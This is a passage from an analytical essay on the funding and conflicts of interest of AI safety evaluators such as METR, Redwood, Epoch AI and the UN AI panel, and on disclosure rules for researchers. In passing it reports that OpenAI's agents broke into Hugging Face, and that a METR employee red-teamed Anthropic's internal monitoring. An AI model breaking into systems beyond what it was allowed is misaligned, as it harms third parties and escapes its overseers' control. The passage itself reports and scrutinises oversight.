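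They also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. The medians are a fairer comparison because the threshold for high impact differed by group. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations, while a paper with public or non-profit funding needed 893.

The study's title also refers to the "greater insularity" of company-funded work. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, but papers with other funding and papers with none each had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group. The result is therefore weak evidence that company money makes research insular. The citation gap matters more here, because if company-funded papers do lean towards certain conclusions, those conclusions will reach more people.

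Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the topics of AI research at five companies and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, and identified 1,178 about safety and reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks from AI in everyday use, such as misinformation, medical use and persuasion. These words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. After dividing credit for joint work, they counted 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation. Adjusted for the universities' larger output, the universities' rate was about three times the companies' rate.

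Safety as a whole made up 16% of the companies' papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. The share on inaccuracy, such as made-up facts and coding errors, was about twice as large at the companies. Customers notice these faults, so the companies may be studying the problems that cost them sales. But the study sorted papers by employer, not funder, so a professor with a large grant from Google counts as a university author.

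*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared how 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, covered the models' effects on society. The developers reported little, and their reporting on bias and environmental effects declined over time. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more widely and more rigorously. In interviews, developers said this kind of reporting got low priority unless it helped to sell the product or meet a legal requirement. The gaps could reflect selective publication, but they could also have a simpler explanation, that developers didn't run the tests.

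No study appears to have compared the findings of company-funded and independent AI safety research on the same question, as Oostrom did for psychiatric drugs. A researcher could collect tests of the same model for the same risk and sort them by who paid, but AI models change so quickly that there may be few close matches. Undisclosed funding would also put some company-funded studies in the independent group. If company money does affect findings, these sorting errors could make the bias look smaller than it is or hide it completely.

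### Better researchers, and other funders' preferences

Defenders of company funding can reply that companies pick good researchers, so differences in citations or results may reflect talent. This must be partly true, since companies can be selective. Oostrom's finding that drug companies test better drugs shows that a sponsor's choices may reflect real differences in quality. In the example of the 100 laboratories, the one-week test might even be the better method, because the year-long studies might attribute problems to the chatbot that their subjects would have had anyway, in which case company money would be moving the field towards the truth.

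The company would fund the one-week laboratories whether or not their method was better, so outsiders can infer little about the methods from its funding. To find out which is better, researchers have to compare the methods directly, for instance by having both kinds of laboratory study the same users.

Public and philanthropic funders have preferences too. Governments want their AI industries to grow, and some of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety care most about catastrophic risks. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of everyday harms partly on commercial pressure and partly on this concern with catastrophe, which they think has spread from companies to universities. The Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the McGovern Foundation funded their work, and a sceptic could fairly ask what those funders wanted studied.

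Foundation money can also bias a field through industrial selection, which depends only on what a funder prefers, not on why. If a foundation that feared chatbots doubled the output of the laboratories that run year-long studies, the share of papers reporting harm would rise from 50% to 60%, again without anyone changing a result. There is still good reason to worry less about foundations than about companies, because a foundation doesn't usually profit when a particular product looks safe.

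## Conflicts of interest in AI safety research

A safety researcher can have four kinds of ties to an AI company. The company may pay for the research, directly or through a fund. It may provide free computing or access to its models. The researcher's funders may own shares in the company whose models the researcher tests, as some funders of AI safety research do, unlike most foundations. The researcher may also have worked at the company or have close friends who work there.

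Ties to industry exist in other fields, but AI safety researchers find them harder to avoid because they need a company's permission to test its models before release. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay about the groups that monitor AI companies, reports that METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, has acknowledged that companies have no legal duty to allow outside testing of this kind. This access is harder to replace than a donor's money, because only Anthropic, for example, can supply Anthropic's unreleased models.

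### Company money and free access

METR refuses money from AI companies. Epoch AI accepts it, and OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Other groups receive company money through a fund, which makes the financial tie harder to see.

*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main backers of FAR.AI, a non-profit that looks for weaknesses in AI systems: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a research centre called CSET, and the AI Safety Fund. Only the last contains company money. FAR.AI argues that having several funders helps to keep its research independent, which is a good argument because no single donor can then close the organisation. But the five are not fully separate. Schmidt Sciences also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, and so did Jaan Tallinn, who provides most of the money that the Survival and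 Flourishing Fund distributes.

The AI Safety Fund also made a grant to SecureBio, which Anthropic uses as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists a second evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture announced a joint business group to help Accenture's clients adopt Anthropic's model, Claude, so Accenture earns money from a product whose safety it is helping to assess.

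Free access to models is more common than cash. METR discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies (tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and charge for model use). METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an earlier forum post that several companies let METR use their models for general research as well as for evaluations, and she named this as a conflicting incentive. A company could withdraw the access for general research without appearing to punish anyone for a particular report.

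Few recipients disclose the value of their free access to AI models. One exception is MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. Its *Financial Transparency* lists a March 2026 gift from OpenAI, an estimated $120,000 worth of access to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool. METR could publish a similar estimate at list prices, so that readers could compare the value of its free tokens with its cash income.

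### Good Ventures and its Anthropic shares

Anthropic raised $124m in its first large funding round, in May 2021. Its announcement named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. All three men have also put large sums into AI safety research.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through a foundation called Good Ventures. It has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and works closely with Coefficient Giving, which the couple co-founded. In practice, Good Ventures supplies the money and Coefficient recommends where it should go. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it changed its name to distinguish itself from Good Ventures and work with more donors. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley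 $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that most of the organisation's $7bn has still come from the couple's fortune.

The public figures for Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic are estimates. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, put Moskovitz's whole stake in January 2026 at 0.8% to 2.5% of Anthropic, worth $3bn to $9bn. It reported that he had moved $500m of this to a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, wrote that Good Ventures' shares were worth $500m in early 2025 and more than $7.7bn about 16 months later, and that they made up most of its portfolio.

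The two accounts differ on when the shares were worth $500m. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5bn in March 2025 and at $183bn that September, so $500m was about 0.8% of the company in March but under 0.3% in September. For the larger share to reach $7.7bn, Anthropic would have to be worth about $950bn, which would make the smaller share worth $2.6bn. (Both sums ignore any new shares Anthropic has issued since.) So Bass's number is possible, but it could be three times too high.

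If a private foundation holds the shares, they should eventually appear in its tax return, which must list its investments and which anyone can read. The foundation may file as late as November of the following year. If some other kind of non-profit holds them, the public may learn much less.

Even the low estimate creates a conflict of interest. If Anthropic's value fell by 1%, a $2.6bn holding would lose $26m, more than Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI. Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend a foundation's gains on themselves, so they have a weaker incentive than ordinary investors to protect Anthropic's value. But a fall would still leave them with less to give away, and if Longterm Wiki is right, Moskovitz kept most of his Anthropic shares outside the non-profit.

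Open Philanthropy published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, with a section on investigating and recommending grants. Such a policy can remove a programme officer from a decision about a friend's organisation. It can't do much about the main donor's shares in Anthropic, because every grant to an evaluator of Anthropic would raise the same conflict. Removing that conflict would require the donor to sell the shares or the evaluator to find another funder.

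### Which evaluators the money reaches

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient and Good Ventures have directed about $336m to AI safety research since 2017, or 30% to 40% of all tracked funding. (The essay later gives this figure as Coefficient's total for all causes, which is wrong by a factor of about 20.) Good Ventures is the largest funder, but a third of the total doesn't justify Bass's description of it as the "overwhelming funder" of the organisations around Anthropic.

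Some individual evaluators depend much more heavily on Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists at least $34.6m from Coefficient since March 2025, including one grant of $8.5m in April 2025. Coefficient has also given $36m to Redwood Research, a non-profit that develops ways to control AI systems that might misbehave. Stan reported that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

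Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, so a funder with Anthropic shares might gain if an investigation embarrassed OpenAI. Nobody has shown that this affected Redwood's work. Still, a reader who knows only that Redwood takes no money from OpenAI would miss its tie to Anthropic through its funder.

METR's funding is more varied. Its predecessor received about $1.5m from Open Philanthropy in 2022, but METR's current list of supporters doesn't mention Coefficient. The list includes the Audacious Project (a funding scheme run by the conference organiser TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. It ends with "many others", so a Coefficient grant remains possible. In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71m in six months.

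Several supporters on the list nevertheless have links to Anthropic shares. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records that Tallinn gave METR $548,000 in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, mostly in matching funds. Schmidt Sciences is the Schmidt family's organisation. Some of METR's individual donors work at Jane Street, a trading firm that Anthropic named among its investors in September 2025. Tallinn's gift is small beside $71m, and these people may have sold some or all of their shares. But METR's rule against company money doesn't cover investors, and its donor list doesn't show which donors have invested.

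SaferAI, which rates AI companies on how well they manage risk, has a closer tie to Anthropic. Its main funder is Tallinn, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. Anthropic ranks first in its ratings, though SaferAI has lowered the company's score twice, from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* judged the ratings to be rigorous but noted that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. That criticism is fair, and SaferAI could quickly address it by writing a page about its funder and its adviser.

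### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a larger stake than any of these funders. It owns 26% of OpenAI, controls the company and shares most of its directors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) valued the foundation's assets at roughly $130bn, nearly all in OpenAI shares.

The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it doesn't have to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, as a private foundation does. For the foundation, 5% would be about $6.5bn. In its first big round of grants after OpenAI's restructuring, it gave $40.5m, or about 0.03% of its assets, to more than 200 non-profits. It has pledged $25bn for health research and "technical solutions to AI resilience", but in January 2026 OpenAI wouldn't say when the foundation would spend the money.

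If the OpenAI Foundation spends even a few billion dollars on safety research, it could become the field's largest funder. A researcher who found a serious fault in ChatGPT would then reduce the value of the funder's main asset, its stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, presents this link as an advantage because the charity gets richer as the company succeeds. The link is bad for grants to people who test OpenAI's models, though it may be an advantage for grants to hospitals or food banks.

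The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which controls the maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, is a useful comparison because its fortune is also tied to one company. But critics of OpenAI's arrangement say the Danish foundation has a fully independent board, clear transparency practices and large, predictable grants. OpenAI could adopt a fully independent board without selling any shares.

Grantees don't always stop criticising their funders. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for the OpenAI Foundation to be more independent. The foundation still gave it $450,000, with no special limits on advocacy, and PICO planned to stay in the coalition. OpenAI has been less tolerant of other critics. During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several non-profits, including members of the same coalition, for their internal communications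 about funding and organising. OpenAI was looking for links to Musk, but the recipients saw the demands as intimidation.

### Gifts from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in early 2026 that the pledges would be worth $37.8bn if Anthropic went public at its valuation of $380bn. Many other employees also plan to give, often to causes favoured by effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar), which include AI safety.

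Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects the planned share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy. METR's $71m would be less than 0.2% of that.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the kinds of non-profit that might do these reviews.

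METR has gradually tightened its rule on gifts from employees of AI companies. It used to accept them within limits, which Barnes said excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of METR's funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it now refuses any gift that an employee of a leading AI company makes or directs. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the research group MIRI had no published policy on such gifts.

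METR's rule is among the strictest in the field, but it has a gap involving pooled funds. METR accepts money from the pooled funds of Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors and, according to Transformer, is likely to receive gifts from Anthropic's staff. A gift would break the rule if an employee told Longview to support METR, but might not if the employee gave to a general AI fund and Longview chose METR. METR could ask Longview to keep AI company employees' money out of its grants to METR, which would require Longview to track that money separately.

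Stock market listings could also weaken the conflict. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so an investor may have to keep them even if it wants to fund safety research independently. After a listing and any waiting period, a foundation could sell its Anthropic shares and put the money in an index fund, so keeping the shares, and the conflict, would be a choice.

### Former colleagues and friends

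Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants.

These relationships are older than Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30m in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. The disclosure was unusually frank, and it shows how small the field was. Many of the same people now hold senior jobs in it.

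METR has similarly disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it has worked from a shared office that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quoted this statement and argued that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. Those rules would normally require an accountant to step aside if they had lived with or dated the people whose books they were checking.

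METR also hires from other organisations in its field. Barnes used to work at OpenAI. The technical staff include Joe Benton, a former Anthropic researcher, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy. This experience is valuable because someone who has helped build safety tests inside a company knows those tests' weaknesses. An evaluator could exclude recent employees from reviews of their old company, as accounting firms do, but this is harder with a staff of a few dozen than in a firm of thousands.

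### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic gave them workspace and company equipment. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto, but Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information.

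METR pays for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its first big study under these terms, though it used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, starting before the October announcement. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

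METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says so at the top, because METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible, but readers can't check the central argument and have to trust METR, so METR's independence matters more here than it would in a study that others could repeat.

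Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The November finding also shows why bias is hard to define in this field. In a drug trial, everybody knows which result the sponsor wants. But a finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before is alarming to people who worry about AI and attractive to anyone thinking of buying Anthropic's shares. So even a reader who knew every funder couldn't easily say which way the funding might bias the result.

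METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research, and found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published a second review that anticipated them.

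Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones, which no outsider could have done without it. Markus Brinsa (2026) describes one case in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

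### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks could greatly benefit a company that is about to release a model.

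METR's ban on company money also applies to OpenAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the other three. Apollo has received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, to which OpenAI contributed. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a start-up that sells tools for understanding what happens inside AI models. OpenAI has therefore given access to an assessor partly owned by its main rival. That could make Goodfire less likely to flatter OpenAI, but Anthropic would still gain if the assessment went badly for OpenAI.

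Having four assessors is better than having one. If they examine the same system and disagree, readers learn something about how much the result depends on who does the work. The benefit is smaller if each studies a separate question.

### The critics

People who agree on little else have criticized these arrangements. Bass wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll", which is false because METR takes no money from AI companies. He argued more carefully that METR's funders would suffer if Anthropic failed, and that METR therefore has to avoid harming it. This is partly right, since some funders have invested in Anthropic. But many others on METR's list, such as Pew and the British government, would not suffer much if Anthropic failed.

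The Foundation for Freedom Online, a free-speech group founded by a former Trump administration official, worries about political power. Its report *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a cycle in which safety groups publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists pay for journalism about them, and public fear creates demand for more evaluators. Some of its evidence is weak, such as the immigration views of METR's chief executive, which have nothing to do with testing AI. But evaluators do have an interest in people believing that AI needs evaluating, whoever their donors are. Disclosing their funding wouldn't reveal this interest, because it comes from the job itself.

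Some campaigners think the safety groups are too soft. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Outsiders can't tell whether she is right, since funders reject applicants for many reasons. But the result she describes would be an ordinary case of industrial selection, in which groups that want to work with AI companies grow while those that want to stop them don't.

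Gyges's objection concerns authority more than money. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR had earlier made a similar point in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, which states that METR hadn't meant to claim to be "providing meaningful oversight or accountability". Its work inside Anthropic now goes much further than it did then, but a company's promise of access is still weaker than a law.

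Defenders can fairly ask who else would pay. Redwood's tax filings show income of $10m in 2023 and only $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9m. A charity may record a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it, so the fall probably looks worse than it was. Even so, an organisation with so few donors is fragile. Coefficient has asked other funders to enter the field and correct its "blind spots". If safety groups refused every donor with AI shares before finding others, some would have to close, and AI companies would face less scrutiny.

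### The UN's AI panel

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and is supposed to give governments an impartial account of the evidence. On 25 September 2026, Nafeez Ahmed reported in an investigation for the British news site Byline Times that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

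Indirect financial ties to industry are also easy to find among AI safety researchers. The UN's *Panel Members* states that Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, also leads LawZero. LawZero's first donors included Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Bengio has been one of the best-known critics of how AI companies handle risk, so the connection hardly proves that the donors control him. But the panel ought to disclose it to readers of its reports, and doing so would not be an admission of bias.

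In July Jason Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, had already pointed out that they couldn't. The panel named its funders, which were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It didn't give amounts or conditions, or publish members' declarations of interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". They wanted full declarations and a standing committee that could require members to withdraw from some decisions. (One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the publisher of their article has also received Omidyar money. The article disclosed both facts.)

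According to Citizen Portal, a UN official promised safeguards against conflicts of interest when members of the UN's AI panel were appointed, and said the members would work unpaid. This saves money and keeps governments from buying opinions, but it also means that every member depends on income from elsewhere, so declarations of interest matter more. CFR's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* traces the gap to the panel's founding resolution, which governments left vague because they couldn't agree on detailed rules.

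Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the panel relied on evidence from AI companies and people close to them. One example was an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling, the kind of measurement METR is best known for. A conflict of interest at one evaluator can therefore affect an international report whose readers may never have heard of the evaluator.

### What public money would change

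Governments could replace some of this funding, and they already pay for some safety research. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute as a funder and has a contract with the European Union's AI Office. A government grant doesn't involve Anthropic shares or depend on a successful stock market listing. It might also let groups like Redwood plan several years ahead.

Public funding sometimes includes private money. The UK institute takes contributions from OpenAI and Anthropic for its Alignment Project, although there is no sign that any of this reaches METR. In the United States, NSF made $10.9m of AI safety grants through a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy, the field's largest private funder. The researchers dealt with NSF, but Open Philanthropy helped pay for the grants.

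Governments also have conflicts of interest. They want tax revenue and jobs from AI companies, and they buy AI for their armies and offices. They may also have political disputes with a company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the decision after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues describe this as an act of executive discretion without a statutory process. An evaluator that relied on the same government for most of its income might hesitate to say publicly whether the models were safe.

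Money alone wouldn't solve the problem of access either, because even a well-funded public evaluator would need a company's permission to test an unreleased model unless a law gave it that right. The bank supervisors whom Amodei mentioned have legal powers. In the United States, national banks also fund their main supervisor through compulsory fees. They can't choose the examiner or withhold the fee after a bad report, so payment by the company does much less damage than it would in a voluntary arrangement. A legislature could create a similar system for AI, with fees from every large developer and a legal right of entry.

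Personal ties to industry would remain even if AI safety research were publicly funded. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. He reported in 2009 that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. The examiners had secure public funding and a legal right to be in the banks, but some still found it hard to challenge people they worked beside every day.

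## What current rules require and how much goes undeclared

A university researcher who studies AI may have to declare outside money to the university, to public funders, and to the journal or conference that publishes the work. These bodies want the information for different reasons, so they set different limits and look back over different periods. The rules for AI researchers nearly always trace money only as far as the organisation that paid it out, while some other fields have laws that trace it further back. Researchers also break the rules. A careful check of social media research in leading journals found that most papers with company ties didn't mention them.

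### Personal payments

The main American rule on conflicts of interest in health research, 42 CFR Part 50, Subpart F, covers anyone responsible for research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or another part of the Public Health Service. It is most likely to apply to AI researchers when they test something like a therapy chatbot.

Researchers must declare to their own university any company that has paid them more than $5,000 in the past twelve months, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. If the company is publicly traded, the value of any shares they own counts toward that total. If it isn't, they must declare even a single share, which matters in a field with so many start-ups. Payments to a spouse or dependent children, and shares they own, also count.

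Researchers make these declarations by the time they apply for a grant, then every year, and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest. An interest counts as a financial conflict only if a university official decides that it is related to the research and could "directly and significantly affect" the work. The university must then write a plan to manage the conflict, for example by appointing an independent monitor or having the researcher sell any related shares, and must report the conflict to the funder before spending any of the grant.

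The public sees much less. The university must post the conflict online, or describe it within five business days to anyone who asks in writing, but only if one of the project's senior people still holds the interest. The posting or reply gives the company's name and a rough value, such as $20,000 to $40,000. The university can keep an interest private if the official decided it was harmless.

These requirements cover money that a person receives, so they miss most of the money that laboratories receive. Suppose a professor with an NIH grant is testing a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot's maker pays the professor $8,000 for advice, the professor must declare it. If the maker gives the university $500,000 for the professor's laboratory, the professor does not have to declare it under this rule, even if the gift covers part of the professor's salary, because the rule exempts salary from the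 university.

The rule requires a university that passes part of its grant to another institution to make sure that the researchers there also declare their interests. But it doesn't require anyone to find out who funds an organisation that pays a researcher. If a non-profit that depends on AI companies' donations pays a professor $8,000, the professor declares only the non-profit.

NSF's policy for its own grants is looser. Researchers needn't declare payments totaling up to $10,000 over twelve months, or shares worth up to $10,000 unless they own more than 5% of the company. The University of California's *Disclosure of Financial Interests and Management of Conflicts of Interest* applies the same $10,000 limit to NASA grants. NSF's policy doesn't require universities to publish the conflicts they find, and it lets them allow research to continue without conditions if they think that conditions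 would be ineffective or unfair and that the benefits outweigh the possible harm.

NSF also exempts fees for lectures and advisory committees if a public body or any non-profit pays them. NIH's exemption is narrower and covers mainly governments, universities and hospitals. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit, although nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares. If it paid a professor $15,000 to sit on an advisory committee, the professor would have to declare the fee under an NIH grant but not under an NSF one.

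### NSF's exemption for gifts

NSF separately asks applicants to list their other research support. It uses the list to check whether they have time for the project and whether somebody else is already paying for it, according to Stanford's *NSF Current and Pending Support Resources*. The current requirements also implement a presidential memorandum on research security, and several deal with foreign governments.

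NSF's (2024) table of required disclosures covers all resources available for an applicant's research, whether or not they have monetary value, including company and foundation grants and students paid by an outside organisation. Applicants must also report any consulting contract that requires them to hide their ties to the client. Such terms exist in AI research, for example in Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI, which stopped Epoch from naming its funder.

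Two exemptions let applicants leave a lot of company money undeclared. They can omit support that has ended, so a professor whose company grant finished in December could apply to NSF in January without mentioning it. They can also omit unrestricted gifts, which are among the most common ways technology companies support academics.

NSF's definition of a gift includes cash, licences, "special access", equipment time and research data, as long as the donor expects nothing in return. Free access to an unreleased AI model fits that definition well, and cloud credits probably do too. The in-kind support that AI safety researchers find hardest to replace may therefore never appear on the list.

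Universities have to decide when a donor expects nothing in return. Stanford tells its researchers that a contribution isn't a gift if the donor receives a benefit, such as access to students, facilities or results, and that they must report such a contribution if it is worth $5,000 or more. By that standard, a company that gives researchers free access to a model in order to learn about the model's faults may not be making a gift. However, if several donors have paid into the same gift fund, Stanford lets researchers list the source as "multiple donors", without naming any company. Caltech's *Disclosure Chart* shows that NIH also separates donations that come with an expectation from those that don't.

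NSF doesn't publish these lists, so they are no help to somebody reading a paper.

The rules may soon change. NSF planned a new edition of its grant guide for fiscal 2026 but deferred it while the White House rewrote the government-wide rules, so the 2024 edition still applies, with supplements. In July 2026 NSF proposed a replacement. Cobb (2026), in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG*, lists the main changes, which include updated rules on foreign money, with a $50,000 threshold, and wider powers to end grants when priorities change. Cobb does not mention company gifts. The comment period closed in August, and the replacement was still a draft in September, when Neely (2026), in *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*, described the objections of American biology societies.

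### Britain and the European Union

UKRI requires each university to have a system for declaring and managing conflicts of interest, but it sets no minimum sum or number of years, and universities don't have to publish what their staff declare. Britain's national agreement on research integrity, which universities must accept to receive UKRI money, counts hiding the competing interests of a study's funders or researchers as misconduct. The American rules contain nothing so broad. But researchers can declare only what they know about a funder, and the agreement doesn't require funders to tell them.

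The standard grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, covers any "direct or indirect interest" that could make the work less impartial, and grant holders must report such an interest to the funding body without delay. The agreement sets no minimum sum. Its wording could include company money that arrives through a foundation, but a grant holder who has never asked where the foundation gets its money would have nothing to report. The public doesn't normally see the reports.

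### Statements in papers

Readers rely mostly on what authors disclose in the paper itself. Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has asked authors for a funding statement listing the money and other help that supported the paper and, separately, related income from the previous three years, such as consulting fees. Authors add the statement only to the final version, because reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper. Anonymity protects unknown authors from prejudice, but it also means reviewers judge the paper without knowing who paid for it.

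The other two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, have generally left authors to thank their funders in the acknowledgments. In the database that Gnewuch and colleagues used, 39% of papers from ten top AI conferences in 2018–2022 listed no funder. Some of those papers probably had no outside funding, but readers can't tell which.

Journals usually require more disclosure than the NIH and NSF conflict rules, which cover twelve months. *Nature* requires authors to declare interests from the past three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. These declarations are public, but editors mostly accept them without checking.

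Journals also tend to define a financial conflict by the funder's own interests. *Nature*, for instance, asks about support from organisations that could gain or lose financially from the publication. That clearly includes an AI company but probably not a foundation that passes on the company's money, so an author might acknowledge the foundation's support and still truthfully declare no competing interests.

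### Tax returns

An American charity must name in its public tax return each organisation in the United States to which it gave more than $5,000 during the year. It also reports its large donors to the tax authorities, but the public copy omits their names unless the charity is a private foundation.

Filing is also slow: returns can be filed as late as the following November, so a grant from January 2026 might not become visible until late 2027. By then the researcher may well have published the results.

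The table shows what these rules would reveal about three payments from the same AI company.

| Rule | Company pays a professor $8,000 for advice | Company gives the university $200,000 for the professor's laboratory, with no conditions | Company gives to a foundation, which makes a grant to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH conflict rule | Professor tells the university; public only if the university finds a conflict | No report | No report |
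| NSF conflict policy | No report, as the sum is under $10,000 | No report | No report |
| NSF list of other support | Professor tells NSF if the advice involves research or could affect the professor's own | No report | Professor tells NSF about the foundation |
| NeurIPS and journal statements | Paper should name the company if the advice is related | Paper should name the company if the gift supported the work | Paper should name the foundation |
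| Charity tax returns | Nothing | Nothing that names the company | Foundation names the university; the company appears only if the foundation is a private one |

Disclosure statements in papers work best for direct payments, including the large gift that no government rule covers. None of the professor's reports would name the company behind the foundation.

### How many ties authors leave out

Joseph Bak-Coleman, Jevin West, Cailin O'Connor and Carl Bergstrom tested how well authors follow journals' disclosure rules in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (January 2026). They found 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then searched published papers and the companies' award announcements for each author's ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A tie counted if it was funding, employment or joint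 work with a company's employees within the journal's look-back period. They checked all the funding and employment ties by hand.

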